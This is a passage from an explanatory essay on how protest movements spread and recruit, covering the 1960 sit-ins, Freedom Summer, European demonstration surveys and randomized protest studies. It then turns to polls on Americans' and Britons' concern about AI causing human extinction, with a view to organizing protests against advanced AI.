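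| What the city had | Odds of a first sit-in multiplied by | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper from a city with a new sit-in | 2.9 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| An athletic link to a city with a new sit-in | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| A chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) | 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| An NAACP college chapter | 2.1 | just over 1 to 4.4 |
| An affiliate of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) | 1.9 | 0.9 to 4.0 |
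| An NAACP youth council | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |

Newspaper links had a clear effect, but athletic links did not. If athletic links had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from 1 as the one observed about 30 percent of the time (p = .30).

The number of NAACP members in a city had no detectable effect on sit-ins. CORE was tiny, with chapters in only 12 of the cities and about 7 percent of the NAACP's income, but it had long experience with sit-ins. Its Tallahassee chapter, which led the sit-ins there, had 18 dues-paying members. Andrews and Biggs conclude that a small group of committed activists who were ready to act when the news came mattered more than a large membership. A local organization was neither necessary nor sufficient for sit-ins. Six cities had sit-ins without any civil rights organization, while New Orleans had an SCLC affiliate but no sit-ins, because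 Dillard University threatened to expel students who took part.

### From odds to daily chances

Andrews and Biggs describe a "typical" city with 16 Black college students and an NAACP branch but no other civil rights organization. On a Thursday, Friday or Saturday, when sit-ins were most common, its chance of a first sit-in was .0022, or about 1 in 450. With a CORE chapter it would have been .0064, and with 425 Black college students instead of 16, it would have been .0197. If conditions had stayed the same for all ten weeks, the chance of a sit-in would have been about 10 percent in the typical city, about 27 percent with a CORE chapter and about 63 percent with 425 students. The number of Black college students was the best predictor of sit-ins.

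A sit-in 100 miles away raised the typical city's daily chance of having a sit-in from .0022 to .0029, and one 10 miles away raised it to .0082. If the city 100 miles away published a newspaper that circulated in the typical city, the chance was about .0083, roughly the same as for a sit-in 10 miles away.

CORE chapters and newspaper links have the same odds ratio, but a chapter raised a city's chance of a sit-in every day, while a newspaper's additional effect lasted only three days after sit-ins began in its home city. That effect was also rare, because on about 97 percent of city-days, no city with a locally circulating paper had begun sit-ins in the previous three days. However, the measure misses a lot of news, since newspapers also reported on sit-ins outside their home cities. The tripled odds are good evidence that news could spread the protest, but they don't show how many of the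 66 sit-ins it caused.

Andrews and Biggs also read every issue of four large Southern newspapers from those ten weeks. Each paper mentioned between half and three-quarters of the cities with sit-ins, so a regular reader would have known that the protest was spreading. The papers were more likely to mention recent or nearby sit-ins, which also had the most influence on other cities. But coverage declined less steeply with distance than influence did, so news coverage may explain only part of the influence of nearby sit-ins. Friends in the next town could explain some of the rest, as could students' sense that a nearby city was much like their own.

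### How much the athletic links can rule out

The evidence against friendship as a channel between cities is weaker than the evidence for news. A student's closest friends in another city were probably siblings, cousins and old classmates, and a basketball schedule is a poor guide to where they lived. Suppose that having such friends in a protesting city really did triple the odds of a sit-in, but that only one athletic link in five came with such friendships. If cities without athletic links had none, the average effect of a link would be

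0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

This is well inside the plausible range of 0.8 to 1.8. A strong effect of friendship could therefore have gone undetected.

The students' own accounts make such an effect less likely. Paul Wehr, who studied the North Carolina protesters in 1960, found hardly any contact between those in different cities. Ella Baker, who ran the SCLC's headquarters and brought the student leaders together at a conference that April, also recalled "little or no communication" between them. Julian Bond, one of the Atlanta leaders, described meeting people at the conference whom he had seen only on television or in newspapers, in the radio interview *Founder Julian Bond Remembers 50 Years Of SNCC*. Andrews and Biggs searched contemporary reports and later interviews and found no protester who had first heard of the sit-ins from a personal acquaintance in another city.

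However, Andrews and Biggs found a few cases in which activists called or visited people in other cities. On February 10, a minister in North Carolina phoned James Lawson, who ran a workshop on nonviolence in Nashville, and urged him to start sit-ins there. A CORE organizer called members in Tallahassee and encouraged them to begin on February 13, which they did. Andrews and Biggs count these calls as the work of organizations, but they were also conversations between people who knew each other. An organization is especially hard to distinguish from a network of friends when it has 18 members.

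### From the headline to the group

News reports brought the idea of a sit-in to a city, but holding one took a group. Charles Jones, a student leader at Johnson C. Smith University in Charlotte, heard about Greensboro on his car radio. He began organizing his fellow students the next day, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Charles Jones*, and held a meeting on February 8, according to Axios' *Remembering civil rights leader Charles Jones* (2020). Charlotte's first sit-in took place the day after the meeting. Jones led more than 200 of the university's students in protests that month, according to Johnson C. Smith University (2020).

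In Atlanta, Lonnie King read about Greensboro in a newspaper. According to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Atlanta Student Movement*, he went to a campus hangout and told two other students, Joseph Pierce and Julian Bond, "Let's make it happen here." King calls Pierce a good friend in his own account, *Remembering the Atlanta Student Movement of 1960*, from the Civil Rights Movement Archive. Bond says in a recording transcribed by the journal Southern Spaces that he hardly knew King. So the person who passed on the news did not have to be a close friend. These are memories from long afterwards, and the accounts differ on which newspaper King was reading.

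Andrews and Biggs compare this sequence to the two-step flow of communication, with King and Jones as the opinion leaders. The sit-ins fit the hypothesis better than the experiments on news and discussion do, because nobody assigned King to read the paper or arranged for him to talk about it. The sit-ins also show why comparing cities can give a different answer from interviewing participants. If one student in each city reads the news and recruits 200 others in person, a researcher comparing cities will find that news spread the protest, while one interviewing participants will find that most joined because of someone they knew.

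The evidence for the second step comes mainly from the leaders' stories, since Andrews and Biggs had data on cities, not individual students. *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* (Biggs 2006) analyzes a survey of individuals. In early 1962, interviewers questioned 264 students at 30 Black colleges in the South. Only three had not heard of the sit-ins, but just a quarter had taken part. Among juniors and seniors, most of whom were already in college when the protests began, the share was 40 percent. A third of those who took part reported insults, threats or assaults, and a sixth reported being arrested. By 1962 the students had had two years to hear about the sit-ins, so the survey can't show how many knew in the first weeks. But the gap between awareness and participation suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

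The survey gives only limited support to the idea that campus friendships drew people in. Students who lived in dormitories, where they presumably had more friends close by, were no more likely to protest than those who lived elsewhere. Students who often went to church were less likely to protest, even though having activist SCLC ministers in a city made protest more likely. Biggs estimates that a typical student who attended church frequently had a 45 percent chance of taking part, compared with 73 percent for one who seldom went. He suggests that church left less time for protest, or that devout students disliked confrontation. Belonging to a close community evidently doesn't help a protest unless that community supports it.

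Dormitories and churches don't directly measure friendship with protesters, and the survey didn't ask students which of their friends had joined. The records of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in Mississippi, do contain that information for volunteers.

### Knowing how many others had joined

Awareness alone was not enough to start a sit-in, since the protests did not begin everywhere soon after the first reports from Greensboro. Students seem to have watched the number of cities grow. On February 9, when the protest had reached three other cities and was about to reach two more, William Peace, a student leader in Raleigh, complained that it was spreading everywhere and "we haven't made a move yet". Raleigh's first sit-in took place the next day. Andrews and Biggs argue that each additional city made students more hopeful of success, although protesters had not yet won anything in any city.

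This sounds like a complex contagion in which the news supplied the reinforcement. A student could learn from one newspaper that people in five cities had taken the risk, without knowing any of them. In Centola and Macy's terms, five articles about Greensboro would be five exposures to one source, but one article listing five cities describes five sources, each a separate group that had decided to act. The statistical model can't confirm this interpretation, because it assumes a formula for how the effects of several sit-ins add up and doesn't test whether the fifth city had more influence than the first.

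Biggs's survey does support the part about hope. He estimates that students had a 35 percent chance of protesting if they thought most white Southerners favored strict segregation, and a 55 percent chance if they thought fewer than half did. About two-thirds of white Southerners favored it, but only one protester in six believed that a majority did. Students gave these answers after the protests, so taking part might have made them more optimistic, but Biggs thinks this is unlikely because the protesters had met so many hostile white people.

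### Other waves of protest

Evidence from other protests supports the role of news in some cases but not in others. The Temperance Crusade of 1873 and 1874 comes closest to an experiment. Women in hundreds of American towns marched to close saloons, and information about the marches traveled by railroad and telegraph. *Information Networks and Collective Action* (García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim, 2022) used railroad accidents, which cut links between towns for reasons unrelated to alcohol, to study how the protests spread. When the crusade was spreading fastest, one more protest among a town's rail-linked neighbors made a protest in that town six times as likely in the next ten days. Coverage in local newspapers was an important channel. But trains also carried temperance speakers from town to town, so part of the railroads' effect may have come from personal contact.

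The English Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm laborers rose up over poverty and threshing machines, appear to have spread without much help from the press. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that one riot increased rioting in parishes within 10 kilometers by more than half in the following week. Fairs, where people met to trade, also helped the riots spread, but being near a town with a newspaper did not. Aidt and colleagues attribute the effect of nearby riots to personal ties. Andrews and Biggs found a similar effect of distance and attributed it partly to news. Neither team observed who had talked to whom, so their interpretations differ partly because they made different assumptions about why distance mattered.

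The audience may explain some of the contrast. Farm laborers in 1830 probably read few newspapers, while 93 percent of Black college students in the 1962 survey read one more or less regularly. Students were unusual even in 1960, since Wang (2022), in *Media Access and Consumption in the Civil Rights Era*, found that radio was the most popular medium among Black Southerners. Andrews and Biggs could not map radio audiences as precisely as newspaper circulation. They point out that the two may have covered similar areas, so radio may account for part of the effect they attribute to newspapers. In *Waves of Empowerment* (2022), Wang estimated the effect of stations aimed at Black listeners by using the fact that hills and mountains happen to block some signals. Counties with substantially better reception were 13 percentage points more likely to have an NAACP chapter in 1964.

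### An audience that already agreed

Black students in the South already knew that segregation was real and unjust. The Greensboro sit-in showed them a way to act against it and gave them evidence that others would do the same. The students also identified easily with the four freshmen, who were their own age and faced the same laws. Andrews and Biggs consider these unusually good conditions for a protest to spread. The sit-ins are therefore evidence about how people come to act on a belief they already hold, but they provide little evidence about whether news can create the belief.

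Most people who read about a march against advanced AI don't yet believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, or don't consider the risk urgent. The closest match to the students of 1960 may be employees of AI companies who already worry in private. If staff at one company walked out, the news could affect worried staff at another, even those with no friends among the people who walked out. Members of the public would first have to accept the reason for the walkout.

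A second difference is the number of people needed to begin. Four students could start a sit-in without any organization's permission, and one who read the news could find the other three in a dormitory or campus hangout that evening. The planned march in Washington requires 100,000 pledges before anyone sets out. If the Londoner reads about a protest and wants to go, she may not know anyone nearby who shares her concern.

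## How people were recruited to past movements

The students who held sit-ins in 1960 already agreed with the cause, and many could find companions in their own dormitories. Movements usually have to recruit from a larger and less willing public. Sociologists have studied which supporters of a cause never take part, and who recruits those who do.

### From sympathy to the march

In 1987, two Dutch researchers, Klandermans and Oegema, published an influential account of the four steps that lead a person to a demonstration, based on the Dutch peace movement and a mass demonstration against cruise missiles. First, she sympathizes with the movement, which makes her part of its mobilization potential, the people it could in principle recruit. An appeal to take part then reaches her through an organization, a friend or the mass media. Next, she becomes motivated to go. Finally, she overcomes barriers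 such as a work shift or a sick child.

Klandermans later gave the losses in one Dutch community in round figures. The last column applies them to 1,000 residents.

| Step | Share who took it | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathized with the cause | 3 in 4 | 750 |
| Received an appeal | 3 in 4 | about 560 |
| Wanted to go | 1 in 6 | about 94 |
| Went | 1 in 3 | about 31 |

Most potential participants who were lost dropped out after they had agreed with the movement and heard about the demonstration. If the organizers had reached every sympathizer, and the newly reached had responded like the others, about 42 people would have gone instead of 31. Doubling the share who wanted to go would have raised attendance to about 62. More publicity would therefore have helped, but less than giving people a stronger reason to spend their Saturday there.

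The Dutch figures come from a movement whose cause most people already supported. A movement against a danger that many people find far-fetched could lose most of the population at the first step, and publicity that made the danger believable would then matter much more.

A larger survey shows a similar gap between willingness and action. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2025) analyzes answers from 10,347 people in six European countries, collected in early 2022. Over the previous three years, 20 percent had taken part in a public demonstration. Another 36 percent had not but might in the future, and 44 percent ruled it out or did not know. In Britain the figures were 12, 37 and 51 percent, so about three people might demonstrate for every one who had. The question did not mention any particular cause, and saying "I might" to a pollster takes no effort,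 so these people are less committed to marching than the Dutch sympathizers who wanted to go.

Personal ties may matter at different stages of recruitment than emotions and beliefs do. In *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, Van Laer (2017) studied recruitment to a national climate march in Belgium, using data on 2,100 potential and actual participants. According to a summary by Mercea and colleagues, anger about the issue and a sense that one's own actions count brought people into the pool of potential participants. Those who also had ties to organizations, friends and family, and who believed that people could achieve something together, were more likely to be willing to march. Motivation and ties together then raised the chance that they went. News reports can make people angry without the help of friends, so mass media could play a role early on and personal networks later. However, this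 evidence comes from one march about a familiar problem.

The Dutch demonstration is also evidence against a simple threshold. *How Protesting Depends on Peers* (Biggs, 2016) includes a review reporting that people were no more willing to go when they expected more of their friends and acquaintances to be there. But when Dutch unions campaigned for shorter hours, trade unionists who thought that many people at their plant would take part were readier to do so themselves. The need to coordinate could explain the difference, because someone at a mass demonstration, unlike a worker confronting an employer, is safe in a crowd of strangers.

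### Volunteers who changed their minds

In the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign, more than 1,000 volunteers, most of them white students from Northern colleges, went to Mississippi to register voters and teach in improvised schools. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Doug McAdam's book *Freedom Summer*, local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days. Dozens more endured beatings and arrests.

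Volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi had to apply in writing. In a 1986 article, McAdam used the surviving applications to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but withdrew. All 961 had cared enough about civil rights to apply, but those who went belonged to more organizations, had previously done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants.

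Belief can still be important. Almost everyone in the comparison had it, so it could not explain much of the difference between them. McAdam argues that strongly identifying with a movement's values disposes people to take part, while past activism and supportive friends encourage them to act on those values. Three-quarters of the applicants were already involved in the civil rights movement, as Biggs notes, so the comparison shows more about how activists come to do something dangerous than about how bystanders become activists.

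Applicants filled in the forms months before the summer, so what happened in Mississippi could not have influenced their answers. But the three differences tend to go together. Someone who has picketed for two years will have joined groups and made friends in them, and she may also have been committed enough to go to Mississippi even if none of those friends had gone.

McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the applications in 1993 to find out which ties mattered. They objected that earlier research looked only at ties to participants, although everyone has several sets of ties, which may conflict. A student might have had a close friend going to Mississippi and parents who were terrified of the idea. Once they allowed for this, neither belonging to an organization nor having a strong tie to another volunteer predicted on its own who would go. Applicants were more likely to go if they linked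 the project to an identity that their organizations or friends reinforced. An example is an applicant who belonged to a church and explained his motives in Christian terms.

That result helps explain why students who often went to church were less likely to join the sit-ins. Church membership could encourage action if a person and the people around her saw the protest as part of their faith, and discourage it if they did not. Similarly, an AI company employee whose closest friends are her colleagues might be drawn into a protest if her team sees itself as responsible for safety, or kept away if it thinks protesters don't understand the technology.

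Evidence from another dangerous campaign supports only part of McAdam's model. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (Nepstad and Smith, 1999) examined Nicaragua Exchange, an American group in the Central America peace movement of the 1980s. Personal ties were again important, but the results cast doubt on whether organizations help recruitment in ways that friends do not, and on whether people take such risks mainly when they are free of jobs, spouses and children.

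### The power of a request

David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson drew sociologists' attention to personal recruitment in 1980. They found that people most often joined a movement after someone they already knew asked them to. Schussman and Soule's *Process and Protest* (2005) compared explanations for protest using a survey of Americans. Being asked to take part predicted protest better than political engagement or free time did.

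Being asked to protest multiplied the odds of protesting by eleven, according to Biggs. If 2 in 100 people protest without being asked, about 18 in 100 protest when asked. Members of organizations were more likely to protest, mainly because they were asked more often.

Recruiters, however, don't choose people at random. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 are keen on a cause. The keen ones have a 20 percent chance of protesting and the others a 1 percent chance, whether or not they are asked. Organizers know roughly who is keen, so they ask 60 of the keen people and 40 of the other 900. About 12 percent of the people they asked will protest, compared with about 2 percent of the rest. In a survey, the people who were asked would have more than seven times the odds of protesting, even though being asked had no effect.

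Chaeyoon Lim tested for this in 2010 and found that requests still had an effect, but a smaller one than earlier studies had reported. Memory may also exaggerate the effect of being asked, because people who turned down a leaflet or a colleague may have forgotten it by the time they are interviewed. The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because six of the studies that Walgrave and Wouters review in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (2014), including Schussman and Soule's, rely on the same American survey from 1990.

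Researchers also disagree about which recruiters are most persuasive. Most think close friends and relatives are, because refusing them is harder and going with them feels safer. Lim found that the strength of the tie made no difference in itself, and that people were more likely to agree if they and the recruiter belonged to the same organization. These views are closer than they seem, since people may trust a fellow member on that subject even if the two are only acquaintances.

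### Why acquaintances keep a chain going

People who agree to march can ask others, and a protest grows only if enough of them do. Walgrave and Wouters studied who does the asking, using surveys of 7,490 people at 48 demonstrations across Europe between 2009 and 2011. Researchers counted off rows of marchers and gave a questionnaire to a particular person in each selected row, so that interviewers couldn't favor people who looked friendly. About a third of those who received it mailed it back. Marchers reported who had invited them and which kinds of people they had invited themselves: partner or family, friends, other relatives, acquaintances, colleagues or fellow students, or members of the same organization.

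The main analysis covers 4,417 people who had been asked to take part. A quarter of them asked nobody else, and on average they asked 1.5 of the six kinds of people. Those who were determined to march, had decided early, talked often about politics or belonged to several associations asked more kinds of people. People mostly asked family and friends, and they tended to ask the same kind of person who had asked them. Students, for example, tended to recruit other students.

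Surprisingly, marchers invited by people close to them went on to invite fewer kinds of people themselves. Those invited by a partner or family asked 0.6 fewer kinds of people than those invited by acquaintances or fellow members, after adjusting for motivation and memberships. Those invited by friends asked 0.4 fewer. Walgrave and Wouters suggest that people invite others to have company, so someone already going with her husband has less reason to do so than someone invited by an acquaintance.

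A simulation based on these results started with 100 recruiters and assumed that half of the people they asked would come. If the chain began with requests to family, it died out after eight rounds, with 222 people at the demonstration. If it began with requests to acquaintances and fellow members, it lasted 27 rounds and brought 621. The arithmetic behind such a chain is simple. If each person brings in r others on average, the total is

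100 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 100 ÷ (1 − r)

Crowds of 222 and 621 correspond to each recruit bringing in an average of about 0.55 and 0.84 new people (r), respectively. This modest difference nearly triples the crowd because it applies again in every round of recruitment.

Both values of r are below one, so word of mouth multiplies the starting group by two or six and then stops. The starting group has to be recruited some other way, which makes a large organization or a burst of news valuable even if personal requests bring in most of the participants. The values may be too low, though, because the totals fit a simulation that counts each kind of person a marcher approached as one request, so asking five friends counts only once. If people typically ask several friends, r could exceed one, and recruitment would continue until the protest took place or the recruiters ran out of willing people.

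The advantage of acquaintances also depends on the assumption that half of those asked will come regardless of who asks. Family would match acquaintances if they persuaded about 76 percent of the people they asked while acquaintances persuaded 50 percent, which is plausible given how many researchers think close ties are more persuasive. Some of the difference may also come from the recruits themselves, because people with many acquaintances are more likely to be asked by one and have more people to ask afterwards. Walgrave and Wouters acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out without measuring how many people each marcher knew.

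If the pattern holds, the Londoner's close friend is a good person to get her to her first protest against AI, but not the best person to turn her into a recruiter. A fellow book club member who mentioned the march might be less likely to persuade her, but if she went, she would have more reason to bring someone.

### People who come through the news

Walgrave and Wouters distinguish hearing about a protest from being asked to join it. A newspaper can tell a million readers where a march starts without asking any of them to come, and nobody will be disappointed if they don't. Friends rarely influence people by example alone, because people often don't know that their friends have protested.

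News coverage seems to matter most for newcomers. Earlier surveys reviewed by Mercea and colleagues found that first-time protesters were more likely to have learned of a demonstration from mass media, or from friends and family, than from an organization. The most frequent protesters had heard about it from fellow members, mailing lists or an organization's website. A movement that depends on its own channels will therefore keep attracting people who are already involved.

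*Activists "Online" and "Offline"* (Van Laer, 2010) compared people at nine Belgian demonstrations who had used the internet to learn about the protest with those who had not. The online group had more protest experience and stronger ties to organizations. The web probably helped the movement reach more people who already knew where to look, but did less to reach people who had never been to a protest. Those results come from an internet of websites and mailing lists. A social media feed that shows posts to strangers could, like television, reach people who weren't looking for protests. Later surveys have found that people who discuss politics or protests on social media are more likely to take part in demonstrations, but this may be because people already inclined to protest are more likely to post about it.

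People in many cities marched against the coming invasion of Iraq on the same day, February 15, 2003, so researchers can compare how protesters were recruited in different countries. Stefaan Walgrave and Bert Klandermans distinguished open from closed mobilization in these protests. In open mobilization, people learn about a march through newspapers, television or posters and come with family or friends. In closed mobilization, organizations contact their members, who come together. The mix differed between countries, which shows that large protests can draw on either channel.

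The effect of media coverage is harder to determine in the countries with open mobilization. Opposition to the war was widespread in much of Europe, so a television report giving the time and place of a protest could bring out people who already opposed the war. Countries also differed in their governments' positions on the war and in the strength of their peace groups.

People who join a march because of the news may also recruit fewer others. In the data on 48 demonstrations, Walgrave and Wouters found that people who came without being asked were especially likely not to invite anyone else. They may have few politically interested friends, or they may have decided to go only that morning. If most people drawn by a headline don't talk to anyone about the march, they will start few chains of requests for the next one.

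### The people who stayed home

Much of this evidence comes from people who took part. It can show how many participants each channel brought in, but not how persuasive each channel was, because that also depends on how many people received the same message and stayed home. Suppose all 100,000 residents of a city see news about a march, and 200 go because of it. A thousand of them also receive an invitation from a friend, and 100 go because of that. A researcher who interviews only the 300 marchers will find that two-thirds came because of the news, even though the invitations persuaded 1 in 10 recipients and the news persuaded 1 in 500.

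Surveys of marchers can also overstate the role of friendship. If 90 percent of marchers have a friend in the movement, that isn't evidence that friendship drew them in unless the share is lower among similar people who stayed home. People also make friends at protests, so a survey taken afterwards may count a friend whom a marcher met at the march as one who brought her there.

Biggs avoided most of these problems by using a survey of American students who entered college in 1967. When they arrived, the students estimated their chance of joining a protest. In a second survey, at the beginning of 1970, they reported what they had done. Of the 11,355 students in the main analysis, from 171 colleges, about 45 percent had protested, most often over the Vietnam War. One in four of those who had expected not to protest had done so.

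Students were more likely to protest if more of their entering classmates had expected to, even after adjusting for their own expectation and more than thirty other characteristics. A typical student had a 32 percent chance of protesting if 15 percent of classmates had expected some chance of doing so, and a 47 percent chance if 50 percent had. The effect held among students who had ruled out protesting when they arrived, so would-be activists choosing activist colleges can't be the whole explanation. It disappeared among students who had moved to another college, which is consistent with the influence coming from living among those classmates.

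Only about 40 percent of students returned the second questionnaire, and the survey did not record who was friends with whom. Still, it is better evidence of influence than interviews with protesters. In the model Biggs used, each additional potential protester among a student's classmates raises that student's chance of protesting by less than the one before. For a typical student, raising the share of potential protesters from 15 to 30 percent adds about 8 percentage points, and going from 30 to 45 percent adds about 5. A simple contagion produces shrinking gains like these, but they don't rule out a threshold, because a college where 15 percent of newcomers are open to protest may already provide most students with two or three politically active friends.

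Participation in a strike at Ohio State University looks more like a threshold effect. Marc Dixon and Vincent Roscigno found that service workers were much more likely to strike when more people in their work unit did. Once strikers made up more than a small minority of the unit, a worker was more likely to join than not. Biggs considers this the most convincing demonstration that people influence one another's protests. The result is consistent with what the Dutch trade unionists said about their plants.

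Other studies that include nonparticipants give mixed results. Paulis and van Haute (2021), in *You will never participate alone*, surveyed 2,801 Belgians about their personal networks and concluded that people pick up the kinds of political activity most common in their networks. Some of this may be because people choose friends who are already like them. Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, interviewed West Germans more than once and found that social pressure had little influence on protest. Wanting the shared goal and thinking that taking part was important mattered more. Friends' influence may be too brief to show up in interviews years apart. For instance, a friend's phone call might get someone to one march but have no effect on the next.

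People are also bad at recognizing what recruited them. Casey Klofstad studied students at the University of Wisconsin who had been randomly assigned roommates. Those whose roommates discussed politics joined more organizations, but the study did not detect any increase in protesting. The students did not notice the influence and thought their actions were entirely their own. Asking marchers whether a friend persuaded them may therefore miss friends who influenced them gradually.

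An experiment in Hong Kong came closest to testing what happens after a first protest. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen university students money to help estimate the size of the crowd at an annual pro-democracy march, a task that required them to attend. The researchers also varied the share of students in the same subject and year who received the offer, and recorded who attended the next year's march, when nobody was paid.

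Students who had received the offer were more likely to return only if enough of the students around them had received it too. The experiment came closer than any other study of protest to randomizing how many of a person's peers take part, and its result fits a complex contagion, at least for repeated participation. Like the sit-ins, the march drew on a cause the students already knew, so the experiment doesn't show how belief begins. If AI protests work the same way, inviting fifty people from one university department should produce more regular marchers than inviting one person from each of fifty departments.

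## What polls show about worry, importance and sources of information

Movements recruit from people who already sympathize with them, and opinion polls are the usual way to estimate how many sympathizers there are. For concern about advanced AI, the estimate depends heavily on the question. Between April and June 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to take the risk of extinction seriously was 59 percent on one question and 4 percent on another.

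### Seven questions about extinction

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and how likely they thought it was. The same month Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charities and funders, asked about extinction within 10 and within 50 years and had people choose the most likely cause from a list. It reports the results in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers a follow-up poll that June about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

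The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name, without choosing from a list, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share who named AI.

| Answer given by Americans, April to June 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Rethink Priorities | 59% |
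| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Named AI as one of three possible causes, without a list | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

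These answers are more consistent than they seem. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as many parents are about kidnapping. They can expect a catastrophe within 50 years but not within 10. They can also think extinction by AI is likely and still consider nuclear war more likely, as 42 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents did.

Numerical estimates of the risk from AI are hard to interpret. In Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*, Americans' most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction this century was about 1 percent, but the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. Many people who say 15 percent to a pollster may mean "probably not".

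### Question order and wording

YouGov ran its April poll partly to check whether the questions in an earlier one had influenced people's answers. The earlier poll, of 20,810 adults, asked about extinction after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. The question about a pause quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the April poll, YouGov dropped the question about human intelligence and asked about a pause after asking about extinction. It began with human extinction in general, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. In both polls, 46 percent were concerned about AI causing human extinction.

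Other causes on the list drew both more and less concern than that 46 percent. Two-thirds of people were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, more than half were concerned about pandemics and about climate change, and a quarter about an alien invasion. Yet when YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, before naming any, only 43 percent were concerned. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction, so the figure should have been at least 66 percent. After YouGov named specific causes, at least 23 percent of people expressed a concern that they hadn't reported a few questions earlier. A headline about AI may prompt concern in the same way, and that concern may be brief.

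YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of the question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent when the question cited the technology leaders who had asked for a pause, and 60 percent when it quoted critics as well. The earlier poll, from the same month, used the second wording and found 69 percent support. That 8-point difference between the polls is twice the largest difference between the wordings.

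### What people mean by AI

Most polls ask about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), published on Our World in Data, compares five American surveys. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. Pew Research Center let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 percent the reverse, a ratio of less than two to one. Many people who would otherwise give a mildly positive view of AI seem to choose a middle answer when one is offered, though the two questions differ in other ways too.

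None of the five questions mentioned extinction, and few people think of it when they hear "AI". When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which technology first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or something from science fiction. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at Pew, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that 95 percent of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, and that pollsters have to design their questions carefully because most people don't often think about the subject.

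People who use AI often can be less negative about AI in general but more concerned about extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 54 percent of Americans who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Frequent users may find AI both useful and dangerous. They may also simply be younger, and adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

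Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, to see whether their answers changed. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the first answer perfectly predicts the second. The share who gave a negative answer barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent, but many individuals changed their answers in one direction or the other. Opinions about something as remote as extinction are probably no more stable.

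Roser included only surveys that chose their participants at random, because opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can give misleading results. In an extreme case, 20 percent of Americans under 30 in one opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3 percent when it asked a random sample the same question. Careless answers can cause this kind of error. If a tenth of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, a true figure of 3 percent will appear as about 8, while a true 46 percent will still appear as 46. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and the Existential Risk Observatory recruits through the survey website Prolific, so small shares in polls like theirs deserve more suspicion than large ones.

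### Naming AI without a prompt

Open questions are less affected by random clicking because respondents have to type an answer. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The most common answers were climate change (58 percent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent) and pandemics (37 percent), while 9 percent mentioned AI. When YouGov asked Britons a similar question in 2023 with a list of options, 17 percent chose AI.

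The open question should have produced higher figures than YouGov's list, since most people wrote down three causes but seem to have picked only about two from the list. The figures were higher for climate change (58 percent, against 38 on the list) and pandemics (37 percent, against 29), but the figure for AI was about half as high as on the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find the danger plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

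The two explanations imply different ways for concern to spread. If people just haven't thought of AI, one news report could be enough to add it to their list, whereas embarrassment should be easier to overcome once several friends have spoken up. People risk little embarrassment in an anonymous survey, which favors the first explanation, but neither poll is enough to show which one is right.

By the summer of 2026, 34 percent of the 300 Americans in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey named AI. With a sample that small, chance could shift the figure by about 5 points either way. The group doesn't consider the number very meaningful, partly because some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously.

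The Existential Risk Observatory calls people who name AI "aware" of the risk, but the label doesn't quite fit, because someone who has read widely about the subject and rejected the argument would leave AI out. So would someone who believes the argument but considers three other dangers worse. Whether people name AI also depends on which other risks they leave out. In the British survey, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Rethink Priorities suggests that these voters had room for a less obvious answer because they seldom named climate change.

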